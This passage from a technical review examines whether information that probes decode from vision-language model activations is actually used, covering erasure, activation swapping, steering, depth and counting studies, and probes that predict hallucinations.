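where $c_w$ and $c_e$ are the centres of the boxes around the worker and the excavator and $A_e$ is the area of the excavator's box. The median was 0.79 for near workers and 2.23 for far ones. Because both versions come from the same cleaned scene and contain the same cut-out, signs of editing say little about which is which.

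Only 80 of the first 500 pairs passed a manual check. Most of the others failed because the worker was too small to identify. Zhou pasted larger workers into the scenes rejected for that reason, and 271 of the new pairs passed. The final set has 355 pairs, four more than the combined total of 351.

The models had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE". Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 84.5% of the near images as hazards, but also 74.1% of the far ones. InternVL3.5-8B answered "HAZARD" for all 710 images. Zhou trained probes on the averaged activations to distinguish near from far, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold. The table compares the best probes with the models' own answer scores. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen near image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen far one, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on near and far images.

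| Model | AUROC, answer score | AUROC, probe | Balanced accuracy, answer | Balanced accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.681 | 0.824 | 55.2% | 74.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.633 | 0.913 | 50.0% | 83.1% |

Part of the difference in accuracy comes from each model's threshold between hazard and safe. In the setting Zhou used for interventions, Qwen's balanced accuracy was 53.7%. The best possible threshold on its own score would have raised this to 64.8%, about halfway to the probe's 74.6%.

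Pairs make it possible to measure this bias directly. Zhou writes the model's score for hazard over safe as

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is 1 for near and 0 for far, $b$ is the average score of far images, $\Delta$ is the average change when the worker moves close, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. For Qwen, $b$ was 0.68 and $\Delta$ was 0.62. For InternVL they were 8.03 and 1.03. Both models gave the near version the higher score in about three quarters of the pairs, so they did react to the move, but from a starting point that already favoured "HAZARD".

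Much of Qwen's tendency to call scenes with a distant worker hazardous comes from the worker's presence. It called 76.1% of those scenes hazardous, but only 11.0% of the cleaned scenes without a worker. Adding a distant worker raised its score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker close. InternVL called every scene without a worker hazardous, so the excavator and the wording of the question were enough to produce that answer.

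This result is also better evidence that Qwen detects the worker than the results from Zhou's object probes. Zhou's training photographs with an excavator came from a different dataset than those without one, so differences in camera or compression could have helped the probes. The probes later detected an excavator in all 140 new photographs, but this shows little because every photograph contained one.

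It is less clear whether the relation probe detects the relation between worker and excavator. Qwen detected a worker in 68.7% of the near images but only 54.6% of the far ones, even though the cut-out was identical, so part of a probe's score could come from how readily the model detects the worker. The worker's position in the picture may also contribute. Zhou kept both workers at a similar height in the image, but the original rule for far workers chose the spot farthest from the excavator, which will often be close to the edge. This could be tested by removing the excavator and pasting the worker into the same two positions. If a probe could still tell the images apart, it would not need the relation.

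Zhou's own test on unedited photographs gives further reason for doubt. It used 140 scenes containing both a worker and an excavator, with someone inside the excavator's operating radius in half of them. The relation probe's AUROC for Qwen was 0.521, close to guessing. Zhou attributes the low score to the change from one cleanly pasted worker to scenes with several workers, obstructed views and human judgments of the operating radius. A probe refitted on such photographs might do better.

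The pairs therefore show that the activations distinguish two placements of the same worker in scenes the probe has not seen, and that the models' answers depend too little on this difference. They don't show that either model represents the operating radius. Zhou's diagnosis that the presence of both objects dominates the decision is well supported for the edited images, but the models may fail to encode the relation in real photographs.

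### Blurring the region a question asks about

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, changes the evidence for an answer instead of the answer itself. For each question, an object detector finds the region that the question is about, and the experiment blurs it. A question about a spoon, for instance, leads to a blurred spoon. The Visual Sensitivity Index measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change:

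$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{blur}},q)\big)$$

The index is zero if the two distributions are identical. Zhang counts a case as insensitive if the index is below 0.05. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive.

Zhang tested whether the encoders represented the blur by training a probe on each model's own encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. The test used 83 images, from a pool of 200, for which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur, and kept both versions of each image in the same fold. The probes were 72% to 79% accurate, while the models' most likely token changed for only 2% to 11% of the images. Zhang subtracts the token-change rate from the probe accuracy and interprets the result as a gap between what the encoder represents and what the language model uses.

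The subtraction exaggerates the gap. A probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time, whereas an output that never changes scores 0. For Qwen3-VL, a useless probe would therefore have produced a gap of 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. Chance correction puts the probe on a scale that also starts at 0:

$$\frac{0.734 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.468, \qquad 0.468 - 0.024 = 0.444$$

| Model | Probe accuracy | Chance-corrected | Top token changed | Reported gap | Corrected gap |
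|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.734 | 0.468 | 0.024 | 0.710 | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.764 | 0.528 | 0.060 | 0.704 | 0.468 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.741 | 0.482 | 0.084 | 0.656 | 0.398 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.444 | 0.060 | 0.661 | 0.384 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.789 | 0.578 | 0.108 | 0.680 | 0.470 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.753 | 0.506 | 0.084 | 0.668 | 0.422 |

A clear difference remains for every model. Qwen3-VL's top token changed for only two of the 83 images, partly because the images were chosen on the basis that its output hardly changed. The selection didn't use the other five models' outputs, yet each model's top token changed for only five to nine images.

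It is harder to establish what the probe detects. Blur is a low-level change, like the sharpening that Ramos and colleagues could detect from frozen encoders. An encoder can represent that part of a picture is blurred without representing whether that part shows a spoon. If the encoder still recognises the spoon despite the blur, the model's answer should stay the same, so a model that changed its answer whenever its encoder detected blur would be worse.

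For many questions, the blur may not have covered relevant evidence. The POPE benchmark supplied half of the 200 images, and half of its questions are about objects that aren't in the image. The detector still found a region for more than 97% of POPE's questions, so for many absent objects it must have marked something else. If it marked a fork when the question was about an absent spoon, blurring the fork would give the model no reason to stop answering "no".

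The error rates support this more harmless reading. Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth of POPE cases where it was least sensitive, though it made no errors on the fifth where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, which supplied the other half, the error rate was lower in the least sensitive fifth (15.0%) than in the most sensitive fifth (25.0%). Zhang reports this reversal and warns that the index needs checking for each model and benchmark.

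Several of Zhang's controls rule out simpler explanations. Qwen3-VL was insensitive to blurring the whole image in only 6% of cases, so the model does respond to images. A separate CLIP encoder distinguished the blurred versions with 82% accuracy, so detecting the blur doesn't depend on one model's encoder. Changing the blur's strength mostly preserved the ranking of cases by sensitivity.

The control with sensitive images is harder to interpret. The probes reached 86% to 91% on these images, and the models' top tokens changed more often. Zhang takes this as evidence that the probes were not too weak and that the language model can respond to visual changes. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the blur was also easier to detect in these images, so it may have changed them more, for example because the blurred region was larger. Matching the two groups by the size of that region would show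 whether the top tokens changed less often in the other group because the blur was a weaker change or because the language model ignored it.

A more direct test would remove the spoon from the image and probe for its presence. If the probe's output changed but the model still answered "yes", the encoder would contain evidence that the model doesn't use in its answer. A good starting point would be the 11 cases Zhang found across the three benchmarks in which three models were all confidently wrong and the blur barely affected their outputs.

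## Changing activations to test whether the decoded information is used

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model never uses to answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations during a run and check whether the answer changes. Some of the evidence below comes from text-only language models, where much of the work behind these methods has been done.

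### Decodable without being needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained text-only models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe on one such model still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%.

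Most of this information came from the initial word vectors, which another system had already learned from text. When Ravichander and colleagues started training from random word vectors instead, a probe on this type of model scored 61.4%, down from 82.5% but still above chance.

VLMs also start from pretrained parts, which encode many properties that a given question doesn't require. For example, Ramos and colleagues decoded JPEG compression levels from vision encoders, but this is no reason to think that a VLM uses them to find pedestrians.

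An intervention can test whether information at a given place in the model is necessary or sufficient for the answer. The information is necessary if removing it stops the model from answering correctly, and sufficient if inserting it changes the answer to match while the rest of the input stays the same. Neither implies the other. For example, if a model has two copies of the same information, either copy would be sufficient, but the model may still answer correctly when one is removed.

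| Intervention | What a changed answer suggests | Why the answer might not change |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the directions that encode a property | The model needed something in those directions | It has another copy, or another route to the answer |
| Swap activations between two runs | The difference between the runs at that place is sufficient to move the answer | The information hasn't arrived there yet, or later layers overwrite it |
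| Add a direction | Later layers respond to that direction | The direction, layer or strength is wrong |

### Erasing a property

The simplest erasure removes one direction. If $\hat{w}$ is a probe's weight vector scaled to length one, then

$$h' = h - (\hat{w}\cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

has no component along it, and the original probe can no longer tell the classes apart. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeat this step. They train a probe, remove its directions, train a new probe on what remains, and continue until the newest probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. Then they pass the erased activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it does its usual task.

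They tested this on the last layer of BERT, a text-only model that predicts words. Removing hundreds of directions could harm its predictions regardless of what those directions encode, so they also tried removing the same number of random directions. With no directions removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
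|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions. A probe could also decode where phrases end, but BERT didn't need that information when it could see the word it was predicting. Seeing the word is also why its accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing the phrase-end information lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for erasing random directions.

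To remove information about grammatical relations between words, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell to 7.1%, compared with 12.3% when the same number of random directions was removed. Elazar and colleagues count this as evidence that BERT needs the relations, but the evidence is weak because both removals left almost nothing of the activation.

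Erasure can also remove features that are correlated with the property. One check is to give BERT the erased property back as extra input to its output layer and retrain that layer. Accuracy for the 45 tags recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, so the loss of the tags was enough to explain the drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing one direction can have little effect even when the model uses the property, although many researchers take a small effect to mean that it doesn't. Suppose an activation contains a label twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a refitted one reads the label perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's answers stay the same if later layers use the second coordinate and fail if they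 use the first. Because the activation still contains the label in both cases, neither result shows how the model behaves without it.

Jiang's experiments used small sequence models that took no image input and were trained on tasks such as tracking whether the bits read so far contain an odd or even number of ones. After one direction was removed, a refitted probe usually recovered its original accuracy. In one model, the probe's accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after refitting.

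On that task and a similar one about permutations, removing a single direction lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, repeated erasure removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above guessing, while erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The single-direction results had therefore greatly understated how much the models depended on the information. The larger figures may still be too low, because in seven of the ten combinations at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions while a probe could still read the label.

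In one run, by contrast, removing 23 directions left a refitted probe with 51.4% accuracy, close to chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. The model either had the information in a non-linear form at that layer or could get it from elsewhere.

A VLM's decoder has thousands of coordinates, so it has room for many copies of the same information. In the 768-coordinate pretrained language models that Jiang tested, only 4 of 16 erasure attempts reduced the probe's accuracy to chance by removing 256 or fewer directions. Anyone who erases a visual property should at least refit the probe afterwards and report its score alongside the change in the model's answers.

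### Swapping activations between two runs

Swapping activations between two runs of the model needs no probe. A researcher runs the model on two images with the same question but different correct answers, such as a photograph and its mirror image with the question "Is the dog left or right of the cat?" They then rerun the first image, replacing the activations of some tokens at a chosen layer with those from the second run, and let the remaining layers compute the answer. If the answer changes to the one for the second image, the swapped activations contained enough information to determine it.

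Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect with a restoration score. If $\tilde{y}$ is the correct answer for the second image, the score is

$$R = \frac{P(\tilde{y}\mid \text{first image, with swap}) - P(\tilde{y}\mid \text{first image})}{P(\tilde{y}\mid \text{second image}) - P(\tilde{y}\mid \text{first image})}$$

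A score of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it had the same effect as changing the image.

They wanted to know how visual information reaches the last token, which produces the answer. It can come straight from the image tokens, or it can pass through the tokens of the question. In one experiment they swapped all the question's tokens at every layer, leaving the image tokens as they were. In another they blocked attention, so that some tokens could no longer take in information from others. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural images:

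| Task | Answers that follow the swapped question tokens | Accuracy change when the last token can't attend to the image | Accuracy change when the question tokens can't attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of one object | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The two methods give different results for object recognition. With swapping, the answers almost always followed the image tokens, so the model was getting the object's identity directly from them. Yet blocking that route did not hurt performance, because the model switched to a second route through the question's tokens. Swapping therefore comes closer to showing which route the model normally uses, since blocking shows only whether it can do without one.

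Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of pure noise together with question-token activations from a run with the real photograph. The model still recognised 81.9% of the objects, which confirmed that the second route works. They warn that experiments with corrupted images can therefore reveal a route the model doesn't normally use. This matters for robustness because a model may process a foggy picture by a different route from a clear one, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

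The swaps cover only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, so the results apply to how it succeeds. The swaps also transfer everything that differs between the two images at those tokens, including properties the researcher didn't intend to change.

### Adding a direction

Adding a direction, also called steering, changes selected tokens by

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. The direction can be a probe's weight vector or the difference between the average activations of two classes. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), a text-only study, points out that many earlier interventions could only remove information. Steering can replace one value with another, so it allows a more specific prediction about how the answer should change.

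*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that ImageNet categories can be decoded from the image-token activations of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NEXT, and that changing those activations can change what the model describes. Linear probes on the averaged image tokens predicted the category about as well as probes on several dedicated vision encoders. The researchers then added the difference between two categories' average activations to all the image tokens. When the image showed hay bales on a farm and the target was "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting but changing the object. Directions taken from the words for the categories steered the model no better than random ones.

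Steering worked best in the early layers, although probes could read the category throughout the decoder. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the model stops using the image tokens about halfway through. They set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time, and doing this after layer 12 barely affected the descriptions' coherence. Measuring accuracy would have been more convincing, because a coherent description can still be wrong. Still, this result is consistent with the steering result, and if the explanation is right, a probe on late image tokens reads information that the model no longer uses.

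The study shows that the category is decodable and steerable. Because the steering directions were not the probes' weight vectors, the study does not show that the model responds to the exact direction a probe finds.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, got a very different result with text-only language models. The models received technical drawings as lists of coordinates and had to choose from eight possible answers to say how two parts of a drawing were related, such as being parallel. Across eight models, probes had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344.

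Liang and colleagues tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel". At the highest steering strength, 0% to 7.0% of answers changed to the target, no better than the 0.5% to 8.2% from steering in random directions. They conclude that a property can be decodable without being steerable.

There are at least two other reasons why the steering might have failed. The three models scored between 0.089 and 0.141 when they answered unaided, so they may have lacked a working connection between the relation and the answer for steering to use. LLaVA-NEXT, by contrast, can already name what is in a picture. The added vectors also had fixed lengths of at most 8, which would have been too small to matter if the activations were much longer, as they can be.

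In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues corrupted one part of the drawing, which changed the probe's prediction, and then restored that part's clean activation at layer 4. The probe returned to its original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that the information travels from layer 4 to the layer where the probe reads it. It doesn't show that the models use the information, because the experiment didn't measure whether their answers changed.

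After LoRA training on 400 labelled pairs, the three models' answers scored between 0.637 and 0.699, while probes trained on the same pairs scored between 0.611 and 0.627. As with Billa's emotion task, training on the task closed most of the original gap between the answers and the probes.

An edit can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use the edited information that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that editing a subspace can change the output as if a feature had changed, when the edit has instead activated a normally dormant pathway.

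An invented example with two coordinates shows how this happens. The first coordinate is +1 if there is a pedestrian and −1 if there isn't, but later layers don't use it and get the answer from another part of the model. The second coordinate is 0 for every ordinary image, but if it rose to 1, later layers would output "yes". The direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ separates the two classes perfectly on ordinary images, because only the first coordinate varies.

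| | Activation | Component along $v$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (+1, 0) | +0.71 | yes |
| Empty road | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | no |
| Empty road, with the pedestrian's component along $v$ | (0, +1) | +0.71 | yes |

The swap changes the answer as if a pedestrian had appeared, even though the coordinate that encodes pedestrians has no effect on the answer. The change comes from the second coordinate, which stays constant in ordinary runs. A probe with a weight penalty would ignore that coordinate here, so it wouldn't find this direction. The risk of being misled is greater if researchers search for directions that change the answer. Makelov and colleagues don't reject such interventions, but they ask for additional evidence that the model normally uses the subspace.

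### Reading depth and writing it back

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) combines a carefully fitted probe with an intervention. The models it studies must decide which of two objects is closer to the camera. In ordinary photographs, the closer object is often larger and lower in the picture. In the paper's photographs, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, and the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. A model could learn these cues and ignore depth.

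To separate depth from the cues, Zou and Marttinen rendered four sets of 500 scenes, each with two simple shapes in a room. In the consistent scenes, the closer object is larger and lower. In the size-conflict scenes, the closer object is smaller and both objects are at the same height. In the vertical-conflict scenes, the closer object is higher and both objects are the same size. In the last set, size and height are unrelated to depth. They also selected consistent and conflicting pairs from photographs with depth measurements.

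Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in 94.4% of the consistent scenes, 50.2% of the size-conflict scenes and 42.8% of the vertical-conflict scenes. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy fell to 7.4% in the vertical-conflict scenes, so it nearly always chose the lower object.

For the probe, they averaged the visual tokens covering each object and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = c_A - c_B$$

A logistic regression then predicted from $d$ whether object A was closer. Unlike in earlier spatial probes, the average doesn't mix the objects with the background, and the order of subtraction indicates which object the question treats as A. But the probe relies on object outlines that the researchers supply and the model doesn't get.

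The main result is that the readout was correct in 99.0% of the vertical-conflict scenes. The closer object is always the higher one in those scenes, so a rule that picked the higher object would score 100% without any information about depth. However, the rendered-scene probe was fitted only on scenes where size and height don't predict depth. That rule would be useless in the fitting scenes, yet the probe's accuracy there was above 97.3% at every decoder layer after the input.

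Zou and Marttinen also replaced the image and kept the question, the direction and the objects' outlines the same. The table shows how often the readout for Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the correct depth order.

| Scenes | Original image | Grey image | Image from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, size conflict | 99% | 52% | 49% |
| Rendered, vertical conflict | 99% | 63% | 49% |
| Photographs, size conflict | 84% | 51% | 58% |
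| Photographs, vertical conflict | 82.6% | 40.3% | 40% |

The readout clearly depends on the image. The scores of 63% and 40.3% on grey images probably come from the outlines, which still determine which token positions the probe reads. In vertical-conflict scenes, a slight preference for the higher object raises the score above 50%, and a slight preference for the lower one lowers it below 50%. The readout for photographs seems to prefer the lower object. That bias lowers its score on the original images too, which makes the 82.6% there more impressive. Refitting a probe on grey images would measure how much it could decode from the outlines alone.

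Familiar combinations of objects don't explain the result either. On photographs, the readout was right for 84.4% of pairs whose combination of categories was absent from the probe's training data, compared with 84.5% overall.

It is less clear what the probe detects in the rendered scenes. They contain fog that thickens with distance and a light at the camera, so distant objects look different from near ones even without geometric cues from the room. These differences are valid signs of depth, but a probe could do very well by detecting only how faded each object looks.

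The intervention strengthens whatever the probe has read. Let $v$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and let $z = v\cdot d$. A positive $z$ means that the readout favours A as the closer object. Zou and Marttinen add

$$+\alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v \ \text{ to A's tokens}, \qquad -\alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v \ \text{ to B's tokens}$$

where $m$ is the average length of the token vectors at that layer. They chose the layer and the strength on separate development data. The correct depth order of the test scene plays no part in the edit, so if the readout is wrong, the edit pushes the wrong way.

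| Model | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, vertical conflict | Photographs, size conflict | Photographs, vertical conflict | Photographs, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 → 90.8% | 42.8 → 71.4% | 77.5 → 78.9% | 75.0 → 80.6% | 89.2 → 87.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0 → 83.6% | 7.4 → 47.0% | 53.1 → 65.1% | 46.5 → 61.8% | 86.2 → 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2 → 51.8% | 34.0 → 37.6% | 60.3 → 52.6% | 39.6 → 38.2% | 85.2 → 78.4% |
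| InternVL3-38B | 39.0 → 44.8% | 24.2 → 32.2% | 70.8%, unchanged | 63.2%, unchanged | 87.5%, unchanged |

For Qwen3-VL-8B on rendered scenes, this is good evidence of sufficiency. Adding random directions left its accuracy under vertical conflict at 41.5%, and adding the depth direction to the last token instead of the objects raised it only to 47.6%. Reversing the edit pushed the answers the other way. Telling the model in the prompt not to rely on size and height lowered accuracy to 36.0%.

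This result is weaker evidence about what the model normally does. The edit strength for these scenes was 1.0, so each edited token moved by a vector as long as the average token vector at that layer. A response to such a large change doesn't show that ordinary differences along the direction affect the answer. In the unedited rendered scenes, the model's preference between the two options varied only weakly with $z$, which suggests that ordinary differences have little effect. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule out the possibility that the depth direction activates a dormant pathway that a random one would miss. Testing whether the model needs the depth information would require erasing it in scenes that the model answers correctly, refitting the probe to check that it is gone, and seeing whether the answers get worse.

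The edit also leaves 28.6% of the answers wrong in the vertical-conflict scenes, even though it nearly always pushes towards the correct object, which the readout favours in 99.0% of these scenes.

In Gemma-4-12B, a good readout did not bring even this much control. The readout at layer 20 was correct in 99% of the rendered vertical-conflict scenes, about the same as Qwen's, but the intervention, at layer 9, raised the model's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%. On photographs with a size conflict, accuracy fell by 7.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 13.3. Under vertical conflict it fell by 1.4 points, well within the uncertainty for 144 pairs. In the consistent photographs, most of the new errors occurred where the readout had correctly identified the closer object, so the edit caused them while pushing toward the right answer. Gemma's later layers may use depth in another form, or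 the edit may disturb something else those layers depend on.

The gap between the probe's readout and the model's answers is also much smaller on photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 75.0% of the vertical-conflict pairs correctly, compared with 82.6% for the readout, and its answers already followed the readout before the edit. Writing the signal back produced a net gain of three correct answers out of 209 under size conflict and eight out of 144 under vertical conflict, and a net loss of four out of 305 in the consistent pairs. On CV-Bench, a separate benchmark, the model's depth accuracy fell from 95.7% to 93.5%. The evidence that the model has depth information it doesn't use is therefore much stronger for the artificial scenes.

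A probe's result can also depend on which label it is trained to predict. At the last token, probes could barely decode which object was closer in the rendered scenes, but they predicted the letter of the correct option with up to 91.3% accuracy for Qwen. By that point the information may take the form of a choice between A and B. A researcher who tested only for the closer object would have wrongly concluded that the information had not reached the last token.

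### Three-legged ostriches

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) study a different kind of error, in which a model gives the familiar answer even though the image contradicts it. They used 197 pairs of images, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited version with three, and asked for the count. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 normal images, it gave the same answer for the edited version.

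Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of the decoder to predict a count from one to nine from the last token of the prompt. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained them on only the 19,753 ordinary photographs in which the model had counted the objects correctly, then applied them unchanged to the edited images. In this report's terms, they are clean-trained probes.

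Because the probes are trained only on images the model answers correctly, the true count and the model's answer always match in training, and a probe can learn to predict either one. The model's answer may well be easier to decode in the last layers, where it is nearly determined. So when the late probes favour two legs for the three-legged ostrich, they may only be decoding the wrong answer the model is about to give.

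Zhou and colleagues say that the true count was strongly decodable in many of the cases where the model gave the familiar answer. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, the probe assigned the true count more than 50% probability at some intermediate layer, and the familiar count overtook it at a later layer. They counted only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out photographs.

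The difficulty is that any qualifying layer counts, which gives a probe several chances to produce the right number by mistake. Suppose ten layers qualify and each has a 5% chance of favouring the true count for reasons unrelated to the extra leg. If the layers were independent, at least one of them would do so in

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

of cases. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the calculation shows that 49.8% isn't meaningful without a baseline. The accuracy of 90% doesn't supply one, because it comes from ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly, and the edited images are neither ordinary nor, for the most part, correctly counted.

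The same data can provide a baseline. One could apply the same rule to the normal ostrich, which has two legs, and count how often "three" passes 50% at some layer. One could also count how often another wrong number, such as four, passes 50% for the edited image. The claim stands if the true count passes 50% much more often than the wrong counts do in these comparisons. Without these comparisons, the percentages show how often the probes produced the true count at some layer, not how often the model had detected the edit.

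The analysis of pairs is better because it measures what changes between the two images. For each probe, Zhou and colleagues subtract the score for the familiar count from the score for the edited count, then calculate how much this difference changes from the normal image to the edited one. They do the same with the model's output scores and use a regression to measure how strongly the internal change predicts the output change. For the 3B model, one standard deviation of internal change was associated with an output change of 0.123 in layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 in layers 24 to 35. In the larger 7B model and a 7B version of LLaVA, the association was also strong only in the later layers.

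At the last layer, the probe's scores should move with those of the model's output layer, because both are computed for the same numbers from the same activation. The weak coupling in the middle layers is more informative, because it means that a change in the decoded count there poorly predicts whether the output will change.

To test for causation as well as correlation, they ran the 3B model on the normal image but replaced the last prompt token's activation at one layer with the one from the edited image. They then measured the model's score for the edited count minus its score for the familiar count.

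| Place of the swap | Average shift towards the edited count | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 27 | 0.067 | 22% |
| After the attention step in layer 27 | 0.227 | 75% |
| Output of layer 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| Output of the last layer | 0.301 | 100% |

Swapping activations at the last layer exactly reproduces the output of the edited run, so 0.301 is the full average effect of editing the image. The edit raises the odds of the edited count relative to the familiar one by a factor of only about 1.35, which explains why the answers so rarely changed. About half of this effect first appears in the attention step of layer 27, where the last token takes in information from the other tokens.

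Zhou and colleagues conclude that late activations affect the answer and earlier ones don't. This is true of the last token, the only one they swapped. After an early swap, all the image tokens still come from the normal ostrich, and the last token keeps taking in information from them in later layers. Swapping all the image tokens at the start of the decoder would have the full effect, because the model would have received the other picture. So the experiment locates the layers where information about the edit reaches the last token in a form that affects the answer, but it doesn't show that earlier activations at other tokens play no part.

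The early swaps hardly push the answer towards three, even when a middle-layer probe can decode three legs from the last-token activation that replaces the one from the normal run. Later layers may not use that information, or may overwrite it with information from the image tokens. The probe may also have detected something other than the number of legs.

They also fine-tuned the 3B model on pairs of this kind, which raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2% on the examples they analysed. Replacing only the original model's middle layers with the fine-tuned ones raised accuracy to 24.3%, and replacing the last 14 to 20 layers gave the largest gains. Like the component-wise fine-tuning of Fu and colleagues, this shows where training can repair the error, which is not necessarily where the error arises.

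Zhou and colleagues blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps and counted the answers that never changed. For the 3B model, these made up 32.2% of answers on average. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. They take this as evidence that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on visual detail. But as in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, an unchanged answer can be reasonable, for example when the object in question isn't in the picture.

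## Probes used to predict failures of running models

To warn an engineer of mistakes, a probe's score only needs to rise when the model is likely to fail, including on inputs unlike the probe's training data. The engineer may not need to know whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

To build such a probe, researchers run the frozen model on many inputs, record which outputs were wrong, and train the probe to predict those errors from the activations. It differs from the probes of Ben-Levi and colleagues, which predicted whether an answer resembled one given without the image. The probe produces one score for each question, or one at every time step of a robot's run. When a score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

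Researchers usually report AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank failures above successes. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but an engineer has to choose one. The detection rate $d$ is then the share of failures that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of successes that do. A fair comparison of two detectors fixes the detection rate, for example by setting both thresholds to catch 90% of failures, and counts the false alarms. If the model fails on a share $r$ of inputs, the share of alarms that are correct, or precision, is

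$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

Suppose a probe catches 70% of failures and raises false alarms on 6% of successes. With these invented rates, 1,000 inputs give:

| Failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 280 | 36 | 89% |
| 10% | 70 | 54 | 56% |
| 2% | 14 | 59 | 19% |

The probe ranks failures above successes equally well in all three rows, but at a failure rate of 2%, four out of five alarms are false. A benchmark of difficult questions can therefore make alarms look much more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. In practice, a shift will often change $d$ and $f$ too.

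### Hallucinations predicted before the answer

A VLM hallucinates when its text contradicts the image or describes something that isn't in it. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before the model generated any text. They gave eight VLMs 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and used GPT-4 to label the answers. They then trained small neural networks on the activation at the last token of the question. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the models and 0.61 for the eighth, FastVLM.

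These results are close to the middle row of the table. Gemma3-12B hallucinated on about 11% of the questions. At the chosen threshold, the probe caught 71% of those cases, and 57% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 6%. For the other six models with high AUROC, precision was between 49% and 54%. Kogilathota and colleagues chose each threshold using the test questions, so precision on new questions would probably be slightly lower even without a shift.

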